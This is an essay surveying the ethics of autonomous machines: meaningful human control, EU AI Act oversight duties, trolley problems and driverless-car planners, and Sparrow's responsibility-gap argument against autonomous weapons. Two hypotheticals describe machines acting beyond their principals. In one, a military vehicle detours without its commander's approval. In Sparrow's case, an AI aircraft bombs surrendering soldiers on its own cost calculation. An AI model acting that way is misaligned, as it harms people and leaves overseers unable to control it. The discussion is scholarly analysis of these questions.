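Formosa and Ryan are right that preventing harm sometimes takes more than safety features. No guard or sensor can settle which patient to treat first, or whether someone may refuse their medicine, so a person or a machine has to weigh competing considerations. But a hospital would often have time to ask a person. In those cases, they say the machine should decide only if asking would be "too inefficient" or unnecessary, which is a much weaker condition than a lack of time. That condition could allow a hospital to take nurses out of these decisions just to save money.

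Robbins later proposed "envelopment", which means giving a machine surroundings built to suit it, as a dishwasher's box does. For driverless cars, this would mean special zones with signs that the cars can read in any weather and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would still face human drivers, who they say are more dangerous. This objection holds only if driverless cars would be safer there, which neither side establishes. They add that a car could still break down in front of another inside a zone. A less complete form of confinement is also possible, in which a company limits its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather without clearing everyone else off the road. Each limit removes some of the situations that the company's engineers might fail to foresee.

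### Meaningful human control

The demand for "meaningful human control" is meant to rule out supervision that exists in name only. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons, and by 2014 it had become central to United Nations talks on the subject. Militaries commonly met the demand by requiring an operator to be "in the kill chain". *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that critics found this too loose because the operator may have too little information or time and is prone to automation bias.

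The term "meaningful human control" still has no agreed definition. The most developed philosophical account, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose fear of open spaces keeps them indoors, even when they see a person in the street who needs help, fails the first condition. A victim of brainwashing fails the second, because their behaviour serves somebody else's reasons.

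Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these tests into two conditions for machines, *tracking* and *tracing*. A machine meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that give rise to them, and if it can do so in other situations too. They illustrate this with an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. It labelled its usual pictures correctly but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

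The same thing could happen with a driverless car. Suppose a company runs cars past a primary school, and everyone agrees that they should slow down when children are nearby. The tracking condition then has two parts:

*If children were nearby, the car would slow down.*

*If no children were nearby, the car would not slow down for that reason.*

One car detects children. Another has learned to slow down whenever it sees the school's warning sign.

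| Situation | Car that detects children | Car that detects the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Children on the pavement, sign in view | slows down | slows down |
| Children on the pavement, a lorry in front of the sign | slows down | keeps going |
| Empty street on a Sunday, sign in view | keeps going | slows down |

On a normal school day the two cars behave identically, so a company that tested them only then would not notice that the second fails the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable, which here would mean testing the cars with the sign covered and on days when the school is closed. They do not require perfection, and they let each field set a reasonable threshold.

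The company also has to decide whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have the car obey the traffic rules set by public authorities and some unwritten conventions of the road, but not necessarily an individual driver's interpretation of them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) gives the example of a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match. The car should take that into account, but the passenger would not want it to corner at high speed.

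The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in a machine's design or use to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving, where a driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash but is responsible because they chose to drink and drive.

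Suppose the company uses the car that looks for the sign. The software engineer knows about this weakness but thinks that choosing safe routes is somebody else's job. The operations manager accepts responsibility for the routes but believes that the car can recognise children. Then a lorry blocks the sign, and the car hits a child. Nobody had both known about the weakness and accepted responsibility for the routes, so the tracing condition fails and there is a responsibility gap, even though every part worked as designed and nobody meant any harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it.

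The company could close the gap by telling the manager about the sign and giving them the authority to keep the cars off that street. Naming someone to take the blame would not be enough. Kozlovski makes this point about the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. Calling the safety driver or a software engineer responsible would not satisfy the tracing condition unless that person was trained for the job and had a practical way to act on their responsibility.

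### Control without anyone intervening

Once the company uses the car that detects children, and a manager understands its limits and accepts responsibility for it, the arrangement can meet both conditions. The car slows down by itself, and the manager may be asleep when it does, because nobody has to watch the road or approve anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend this result, and say that people can control a machine without being close to it in space or time. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control as depending less on who operates the machine than on how well its behaviour follows the reasons and goals of the people in charge.

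Aircraft already work partly in this way. Pilots normally defer to collision avoidance systems in split-second emergencies but can overrule them. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a pilot who fails to check beforehand whether the aircraft's systems will let them do their duty may be responsible for a later collision, even if they can no longer prevent it. Engineers and inspectors may be responsible instead if they made the check impossible or did their own work badly. Changes to the surroundings can also improve control. If a car cannot deal safely with cyclists, giving them separate lanes may be enough to bring the car under meaningful human control. This is another example of Danielson's separation.

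One objection is that this makes the requirement too easy to satisfy. The company's director could order the cars to pass the school at 50 km/h to save time, knowing that they will sometimes be unable to stop for a child and that everyone will hold her responsible. If the cars do as she intends and her reasons are the relevant ones, they are under meaningful human control, even though this control makes the children no safer.

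Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a commander who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon in an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. They argue that the weapon meets both conditions for meaningful human control, and that the commander is clearly to blame. In their view, such control is necessary for a system to be morally good but not sufficient.

This position is reasonable if the aim is to make sure that someone is responsible, but it does not fit easily with the definition of tracking, which requires a machine to respond to the *relevant moral* reasons. If law and morality determine which reasons are relevant, the unlawful attack should fail the test, whereas if the commander's own aims do, almost any obedient machine can pass. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people may disagree about which reasons are relevant, but their account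 does not settle these disagreements.

The tracing condition is harder to satisfy, and the difficult work comes before the machine starts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would need to know before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it could comply with the law in that particular battle, whether staff could switch it off immediately and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. They doubt that commanders can currently assess all of this. On their account, a C-RAM operator with half a second to overrule the gun contributes very little control. Control depends much more on whether the people who programmed and positioned the gun knew what it would fire at and accepted responsibility for that.

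The account began as a way to make human supervision meaningful, but a machine can satisfy it even when nobody is supervising at the time. For split-second decisions, it comes close to the position that people should make the moral choice in advance. This will disappoint anyone who wants a person to be able to stop the machine.

### The legal duty of oversight in Europe

European law asks for supervision in a more familiar sense. Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The precautions must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must allow its overseers to:

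- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for some police and border work. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules resemble the part of the tracing condition that concerns understanding, but Article 14 does not require the overseer to accept responsibility for what the system does.

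It also does not set a minimum time for a human decision, such as the one Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes for weapons. A stop button helps only if someone can press it in time and the system can stop in a safe state. In the 2003 blackout, the operators did not know that their alarms had failed, so the duty to monitor for faults would have helped more than a stop button. The words "appropriate and proportionate" probably leave room for emergency functions that no person could override in time, but regulators and courts have not yet said how much.

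The Act covers AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, but it excludes military systems. It affects cars only indirectly, because the EU must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles. Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed this. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the article will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

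### From control to command

Recent work has tried to repair or replace the idea of meaningful human control. Liu and Xu propose matching human authority to risk. AI could handle routine tasks alone, people would supervise its proposals in moderately risky work, and AI would only support human decisions in high-risk work, including surgery and autonomous weapons. The scheme would work for a hospital that has time to consult a doctor, but it sorts decisions by risk without accounting for the time available to make them. It would require a human decision for emergency braking, which is high-risk but happens too fast for a person to decide.

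Kozlovski points out that the reasons a car is meant to track may not favour a single best action. Suppose that braking hard for a child at the kerb would endanger a motorcyclist close behind, while braking gently would leave the child at greater risk. If neither danger clearly outweighs the other, two engineers could program opposite responses and both claim that their cars track human reasons. Tracing also becomes less clear, because the person responsible could explain how the car works but might have no good answer when the motorcyclist's family asks why it braked hard. The two conditions still rule out a car that responds only to the school sign, but an engineer who meets them may still not know what the car should do.

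In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the word "control" with "command" for military machines. They argue that control implies micromanagement, depends on radio links an enemy can disrupt, and gives up the speed that makes autonomous systems attractive. Command would follow the way many Western armies direct their soldiers. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risks, and subordinates work out how to achieve the result. Devitt had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a different arrangement, which uses instructions written beforehand for a range of situations, like the advance directives in which patients state what treatment they would want.

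Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their version with a fictional battle. A soldier is badly wounded, and the threat of missiles rules out a helicopter, so the commander sends him to hospital in a driverless vehicle. It offers three routes, and the commander picks one with some tree cover and a moderate risk of detection. The commander tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. The vehicle later slows to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but it has entered an area without a signal. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the decision when the message gets through.

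Scheutz's care robot also had a dead connection, and its instruction to consult a supervisor did not cover that case. Command does, because the vehicle acts on the purpose of the mission when it cannot reach the commander. This looks easy in the story because the soldier survives the journey and the commander agrees with the detour. A harder test would be a detour that saved the soldier but revealed the rest of the unit's position to the enemy.

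Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, so much of their criticism does not apply to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracking and tracing account already allows a commander to set limits and leave the machine to act within them. The two groups disagree mainly about responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues say that the chain of human decisions behind a machine always provides a chain of responsibility, and they rely on the controls and norms of a whole military unit for accountability. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one individual who both understands the machine and accepts responsibility for it. The driverless car company shows why this requirement matters, because its engineer and manager formed a chain of human decisions but neither of them met it.

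Command also requires a great deal of the machine. In the story, the vehicle has to balance the soldier's life against the safety of his unit when it cannot contact anyone, which is close to the functional morality that Wallach and Allen wanted. Hepworth and colleagues assume that the army trained, tested and certified it for such missions months earlier. But in their table of command principles, they answer "Yes and No" to whether a machine can follow a commander's intent.

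## The case for making the decision in advance

Before the vehicle in that story set off, its commander had decided how long a detour it could take before it had to report back. A third position in the dispute holds that every split-second decision by a machine works this way, carrying out choices that people made earlier, whether or not they noticed making them. Long before a driverless car brakes for a child, its engineers have decided how fast it should pass a school, how much room it should leave beside parked cars, and how sure it must be that it has seen a person before it brakes. A car that brakes hard at a one-in-ten chance that a shape is a person will hit fewer people than a car that waits until it is nearly certain, but it will also brake for more plastic bags, and the driver behind may run into it. Whoever sets that threshold shifts danger between pedestrians and people in other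 cars.

On this view, designers and regulators are responsible for both making the moral decision and overseeing it. They can spend months on a choice that the car will carry out in a fifth of a second, and they can publish their reasons. But this works only if they foresee the situation well enough to decide about it and the machine then does what they decided.

### How real crashes differ from trolley cases

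Early writing on driverless cars often treated these advance choices as trolley problems. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the comparison is misleading. In a trolley case one person decides on the spot, whereas manufacturers, regulators and the public all have a stake in how a car behaves, and they settle it before a crash happens. A car also has to act on estimates of who is there, where they will move next and how badly a collision would hurt them, while in a trolley case the facts are certain.

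Trolley cases also leave out responsibility. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recalls that students often ask whether they would go to jail for pushing the man off the bridge, and that teachers tell them to set the question aside. After a real crash, people ask about responsibility immediately. Responsibility may also affect who should bear the danger. Nyholm discusses the philosophers Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, who point out that everyone on the tracks is equally innocent, while a real crash may begin with one person's reckless driving. It can seem fair for that person to carry more of the risk.

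Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with automotive engineers at Stanford, doubted in 2018 that driverless cars would face trolley cases at all. A car moving slowly enough to choose between victims can usually stop instead, while at speeds too high for stopping it probably lacks the control to choose. Rebecca Davnall reached a similar conclusion, arguing that if the brakes work and someone is already within braking distance, braking hard in a straight line is always safer than veering off. "Always" is probably too strong, since the next lane may be empty, but engineers can program her rule and passers-by can predict what the car will do.

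Himmelreich thinks the harder questions come up in ordinary driving. In Smithsonian magazine's *The Ethical Challenges Self-Driving Cars Will Face Every Day*, he describes his surprise that his engineering colleagues spent their meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk. Any car moving faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last moment, but nobody wants all traffic to move that slowly. So somebody has to decide how much safety to give up for mobility.

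Copying human drivers would not avoid the decision. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon, in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A car trained to imitate those drivers could learn the same habit.

Software also applies one choice to every car that runs it. Suppose a country's driverless cars approach crosswalks ten million times a day, and an engineer makes each approach two seconds slower. Passengers together lose about 5,600 hours a day, and some pedestrians avoid injury. No individual driver faces a choice on that scale. The engineer's choice is closer to setting a speed limit than to throwing the switch in a trolley problem. Himmelreich concludes that such a choice calls for a political compromise among people who disagree about values, and that a philosopher's verdict on a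 dilemma cannot replace that compromise.

### What trolley cases are still good for

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, accepts many of these differences but denies that they make trolley cases irrelevant. He compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which helps physicists predict how real gases behave even though no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases similarly simplify a situation so that we can see which features make an action right or wrong.

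Keeling argues mainly against the claim that a driverless car only needs to avoid harm. He compares Foot's trolley driver, who may steer towards one worker to save five, with a surgeon who could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. In both cases one person dies and five live, but most people accept the first action and reject the second, so something besides the amount of harm must matter. In his driving example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. A driverless car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill people, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but deflecting the skid. If only the total harm counted, the car would have to accelerate. Keeling thinks it is allowed to brake, because killing someone is morally different from allowing people to die.

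He answers the point about risk with the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. A car that does not know whether a pedestrian will step out can calculate the expected value of each action:

*expected value = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × value of the outcome)*

Sensors and statistics can supply the probabilities, but somebody still has to say how bad it is to kill a person compared with letting one die. Keeling thinks trolley cases help with this.

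Keeling is right that uncertainty does not remove the need to compare outcomes, but he concedes that trolley cases cannot provide the entire answer. Nyholm and Smids are also right that the comparison leaves out much of what matters. The cases do not lead everyone to the same rule, either. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, assumes that a bystander should divert the trolley, but concludes that a driverless car should not swerve to avoid someone if swerving puts others at risk, because of how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed on the road. His rule would forbid Formosa and Ryan's simple moral machine, a car that swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians.

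### Law, owners and public opinion

If people are to make these decisions in advance, someone has to determine which people will make them. In 2016, Mercedes representative Christoph von Hugo told an interviewer at the Paris motor show that the company's cars would always put their occupants first. Mercedes's parent company later said that the press had misquoted him, but a manufacturer does have a reason to promise to protect its customers in the car over pedestrians, who usually buy nothing from it.

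Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, divide a car's moral decisions between the law and the car's owner. Society has already decided that cars must stop at stop signs and keep to the speed limit, so a car doesn't need to deliberate about these rules. For choices the law leaves to individuals, such as which fuel to buy, they propose an "ethics bot", a program that infers its owner's values from their past behaviour and passes them on to the car. If someone buys recycled paper and gives money to environmental groups, the bot might have the car use cleaner fuel and switch off its engine at stops. They give the Nest thermostat, which learned the temperatures a household liked, as a very simple example.

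They answer the worry that a bot might learn to speed past schools by saying that the bot only covers choices society has judged not to be significantly harmful. Their own mixed case casts doubt on this reply. The law requires cars to yield to pedestrians, and the bot would decide whether to leave a wide margin or only the legal minimum. That margin matters a great deal to the pedestrian, who has no say in it. A robotaxi's owner is a company, so the bot would read a company's values. After the Santa Monica crash, NHTSA asked whether the car was cautious enough near a school, a question about the same gap between the legal minimum and what a careful driver would do.

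Another option is to ask the public. For *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues built a website that showed visitors two pictures of a driverless car about to crash. The car killed a different group in each picture, and visitors chose the outcome they preferred. The scenarios differed in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories, though only 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses, according to MIT News.

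As Vice reported, people generally preferred to spare humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Most also preferred to spare law-abiding bystanders over jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues sorted the countries into three clusters with different preferences. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster that included many Asian countries. The researchers argued that a solution ethicists agreed on would still be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars.

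This is a good reason to find out what people think, but a weak reason to program the results into cars. The visitors chose to take part, so even 40 million clicks don't give a representative sample of any population. The pictures also showed details that a car could not reliably detect, such as someone's social status. The philosopher John Harris objects that decisions about life and death should come from slow legal and moral deliberation, not gut reactions to cartoons. The Etzionis similarly argue that a car learning ethics from drivers would learn what they commonly do rather than what is right.

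People's answers also depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car. In an earlier study by members of the same team, most people wanted other people's cars to minimise total harm but wanted their own car to protect them. A regulator who wanted to follow public opinion would have to choose between these preferences.

Germany had taken a different approach before the survey results appeared. An ethics commission appointed by the transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving in 2017. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, note that the first rules make safety for everyone on the road the purpose of automated driving and say the state should license it only if it promises to reduce harm. One of two later rules on unavoidable crashes forbids any distinction between people by personal characteristics such as age, sex,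 or physical or mental condition. It also forbids setting victims off against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Under the same rule, people who help create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not.

The survey found strong support for sparing the young, which the German rule prohibits. If the commission is right that everyone has an equal claim to protection, a majority's preference for the young is no more relevant than a majority's preference against some minority would be. Germany wrote the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics into its road traffic law in 2021.

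The other rule conflicts with the idea of settling every case in advance. It states that a true dilemma, a choice between one human life and another, depends on the particular situation and on people's unpredictable behaviour, so nobody can standardise it or program an answer that is beyond ethical dispute. Yet the car will still do something in a dilemma. An engineer who follows the rule can program it to avoid dilemmas where possible and otherwise to brake, but that is also a decision made in advance, and it will sometimes determine who dies.

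### A program for the principle of double effect

Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya, two computer scientists, wrote a program that applies a moral principle to trolley cases directly. The principle of double effect permits an action that causes harm as a foreseen side effect of achieving a proportionate good, but forbids causing the harm as a means to that good. They describe the program in *Modeling Morality with Prospective Logic*. It is written in a logic programming language, in which the programmer states facts and if-then rules and the computer works out what follows. In outline, it works like this:

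1. The programmer enters the facts, such as that five people are on the main track and one is on the side track.
2. The programmer adds rules of cause and effect. If someone throws the switch, the trolley takes the side track, and if the trolley reaches a person, that person dies.
3. The program lists the available actions, including doing nothing, and works out what would follow from each.
4. It discards every action that involves killing someone intentionally.
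5. Of the actions that remain, it prefers the one with the fewest deaths.

In the switch case, both actions pass step 4, because the death on the side track does nothing to save the five. Step 5 selects throwing the switch. In the footbridge case, the program discards pushing the man, because his body is what stops the trolley, which leaves only watching. If the bridge also held a heavy object that could stop the trolley, pushing the object would pass both steps. The order of the steps matters, because a program that counted deaths first would push the man. The same procedure gives the answer that Keeling expects for the skidding motorcyclist, because hitting him is the means of deflecting the skid.

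The program's strength is that anyone can read the rules and trace a verdict back to them. But in the early version the programmer also wrote the rules that mark a death as intentional, so a person had done the hardest part of the moral reasoning before the program ran. Pereira and Saptawijaya later used a counterfactual test for this part. The program checks whether the five would still have survived if the trolley had not hit the man. If they would not have, it classifies his death as a means of saving them.

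A car could not use the program as it stands, because every fact in it is certain. A driverless car might calculate a 2 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian on one path and a 3 per cent chance of hitting a lorry on another. Neither collision is intended, so step 4 rules out neither path, and step 5 has no certain deaths to count. The principle is little help in most driving, where nobody uses anyone as a means and the only issue is how much danger each person should bear.

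### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, start from that issue. Their planner generates many possible paths for the next few moments, calculates the risk that each path puts on each person, sorts the paths by whether they are acceptable, and follows the acceptable path with the lowest cost. At the next time step it starts again. For each person,

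*risk = probability of collision × harm if the collision happens*

A neural network predicts where other road users may go, and the planner uses these predictions to calculate collision probabilities. It also estimates harm on a scale from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the worst possible injury). The estimate comes from a curve fitted to American crash records and depends on the type of road user, the angle and area of impact, and above all how much the collision changes each party's speed. The lighter party's speed changes more. When a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner leaves out age, sex and all other personal characteristics, as the German rule requires.

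Next, the planner applies a *maximum acceptable risk* and allows a path that exceeds it only if no better path exists. A car behind a cyclist would therefore stay behind if overtaking were too risky, however much time it might save. Geisslinger and colleagues compare the threshold to a speed limit, which also fixes how much danger a society accepts in exchange for mobility. The threshold cannot be zero, because then the car would never move.

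The remaining paths receive a cost for risk, a cost for discomfort and a cost for delay. If every path is unacceptable, only risk counts. The cost for risk is itself a weighted sum of several principles:

- *Total risk*: the average risk across everyone involved should be low.
- *Equality*: the differences between people's risks should be small.
- *Priority for the worst-off*: the most serious harm that anyone might suffer should be as small as possible.
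- *Responsibility*: the risk to someone who created the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule, counts for somewhat less in the total, though never for nothing.

An invented example shows how much the decision depends on the weights. A car has to pass between a pedestrian at the edge of the road and a parked lorry. Path A runs closer to the pedestrian and has a 2 per cent chance of hitting them, with a harm of 0.9 to the pedestrian and 0.1 to the car's passenger. Path B runs closer to the lorry, which reduces the chance of hitting the pedestrian to 0.5 per cent but carries a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the lorry, with a harm of 0.5 to the passenger.

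| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.018 | 0.0045 |
| Risk to the passenger | 0.002 | 0.016 |
| Total risk | 0.020 | 0.0205 |
| Risk to the worst-off person | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Difference between the two people | 0.016 | 0.0115 |

A planner that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that minimises the risk to the worst-off person takes path B. Neither choice is a mistake, and better sensors would not settle which principle to use.

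The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built is slightly more complicated, because its term for the worst-off person counts only harm and ignores probability. The worst possible harm is 0.9 on both paths, so that term doesn't affect the choice here, and the equality term determines it. With equal weights, path A scores 0.010 for average risk plus 0.016 for inequality, or 0.026. Path B scores 0.01025 plus 0.0115, or about 0.022, so the planner chooses B for its lower total. It would choose A only if average risk had more than 18 times the weight of equality.

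Now suppose the pedestrian has stepped out against a red light. With equal weights, the planner switches back to path A if it discounts the pedestrian's risk by more than about 63 per cent. Someone has to set that discount, and the right figure may depend on things the car cannot see. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

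Small errors in the risk estimates can matter as much as the choice of principle. If the chance of hitting the lorry were 3.0 per cent instead of 3.1, the two paths would have the same total risk. No prediction of human movement is that accurate, so a close result is weak evidence of which path is safer. A slower path might also reduce the risk to both people, and the choice would then depend on the weight given to delay. This supports Himmelreich, because the balance between safety and mobility affects every journey, while the two principles conflict only when the paths are close in total risk.

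Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed the car to a similar level of risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed others to significantly less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

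In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered similar total harm under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so the tests left out the responsibility principle. The results show that the planner can redistribute calculated risk, but they are not yet good evidence that it would redistribute injuries.

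The tests used equal weights only as an illustration. Geisslinger and colleagues say that the real weights and the maximum risk should come from a social consensus, and that different countries or even individual users might want different values. Letting users choose seems hard to justify, because passengers would be setting the risk to pedestrians, and most people want a car that favours themselves.

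### Situations nobody foresaw

Scheutz's worry about open worlds applies to the Etzionis' scheme too. The Etzionis mention a metallic balloon that flew in front of a driverless car and confused it. For such events they would leave who is harmed to chance, compensate the victims through no-fault insurance, and have people update the rules if the situation recurs. Compensation and updates are sensible, but chance is a poor default. A car that swerved at random would be more dangerous than one that braked in its lane, and other people could not predict its movements.

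The risk planner handles new situations better than a list of rules because its designers do not have to foresee each one. They choose how to weigh risks, and the planner applies those weights to whatever arrangement of cars and people it encounters. This answers much of Scheutz's objection, since a decision made in advance can be general enough to cover new situations.

It works only for dangers that enter the calculation, however. The planner adds up the risks only to road users it has detected. A child hidden behind an SUV, like the girl in Santa Monica, adds nothing to the total until she comes into view, so the car could be going too fast even if the weights are perfectly fair. A designer can add a rule for hidden spaces near schools, but people often think of such rules only after a crash. One update can then correct every car in a fleet, which training can't do for human drivers, but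 it doesn't help the person already hurt.

### Cars that learn to drive

The planner's weights are numbers that a regulator could inspect. But many driving systems rely on neural networks trained on examples, and a network may contain no line specifying how much a pedestrian's risk counts. Himmelreich saw a mismatch between the explicit rules that trolley cases produce and the systems engineers increasingly build, which have no such rules.

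Keeling concedes that this rules out having a car look up the answer to a trolley case. But he argues, much as Allen did, that a moral theory can be used to judge actions without being the procedure that produces them. Engineers can therefore use a moral theory to design and assess a network that doesn't apply the theory itself.

This counts as a decision in advance only if people can check that the network meets the standard. A tester could run the trained car through thousands of simulated scenes like the one with the pedestrian and the lorry, vary the risks and record which path it takes. If it keeps taking path A, it is behaving as though average risk had more than 18 times the weight of equality, even if nobody chose that figure. The engineers would then have to defend that weighting or retrain the car. The tests might also show that the network behaves too inconsistently for any set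 of weights to fit, which the testers would want to know.

Engineers can also add a separate program with written limits, which rejects any path the network proposes that comes too close to a person or exceeds a maximum risk. The Etzionis described similar supervisory programs that keep learning machines within the law. People can inspect these limits, but the risk estimates behind them may come from another network. The planner by Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, already bases its risk estimates on learned predictions of movement. If its network underestimates how often children run into the road, the planner will apply fair weights to inaccurate risk estimates.

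Recent research still uses explicit planners. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes one that can switch between minimising risk from the automated car's perspective and from that of any other road user, a difference that it says earlier planners ignored. An engineer can change the perspective, leave everything else alone and see how the car's behaviour changes. Doing the same with a neural network usually means retraining it, which may change other behaviour as well. The Etzionis imagine a car that is initially instructed to obey the speed limit but learns to speed from other cars that do. A regulator who had approved the car before this change would have to test it again.

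## The case against letting machines decide to kill

The engineers of a driverless car want it to hurt nobody, but an army buys weapons to kill and destroy, so it has to ask who chose the target even when a weapon works as intended. Some opponents of autonomous weapons object that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths these weapons cause. Others think a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim even if somebody is held responsible for it.

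### Sparrow's argument

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, gave the first objection its best-known form. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft that flies under the control of an artificial intelligence and bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine knew that the soldiers wanted to surrender, but perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A person who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial here. In outline, he argues that:

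1. An army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the people it kills.
2. Armies will eventually stop requiring a person to approve each attack.
3. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the commander who sent it.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. Therefore armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the enemy. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing people, he says, we treat them like vermin. Their families are also entitled to know who decided on the killing and why. He adds a practical reason, which is that courts cannot deter war crimes if they have nobody to prosecute. He allows for accidents, which happen in every war. A weapon fails his test only if it typically leaves nobody responsible, and he thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly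 for this reason.

Danielson cited Sparrow on soldiers who each run too many robots to oversee. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow gives other reasons to expect supervision to lapse. Battles are getting faster, an enemy can jam the radio link, and an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. When Sparrow asked about this, the manager of a US Army robotics programme was quick to insist that a person would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow expects such promises to hold only for a while. Even while they hold, a pilot may have to rely on a computer display that marks each aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it is unclear how far the pilot is to blame.

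The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, in which case the army took the risk. A machine that learns from experience may do things that its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow argues that blaming them for those actions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

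Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, because their errors are like a shell's. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander might then be punished for a decision she did not make or control.

That leaves the machine itself to blame. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, but Sparrow thinks none of this would count as punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that moved people to sympathy. If it could, people would owe it the same concern they owe soldiers, so sending it into battle in their place would only shift the risk to another being owed that concern.

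This is usually called a *responsibility gap*, a situation in which no person can fairly be held responsible for a harm because nobody could foresee or control what the machine did. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in a 2004 paper on machines that learn, and later writers applied it to Sparrow's argument.

### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow describes a weapon that makes enough of its own decisions to excuse its commander, but not enough to be responsible itself. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects this combination as incoherent, arguing that the machine should bear responsibility for any decision it really makes and the people behind it should bear responsibility for the rest. The article concludes that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle.

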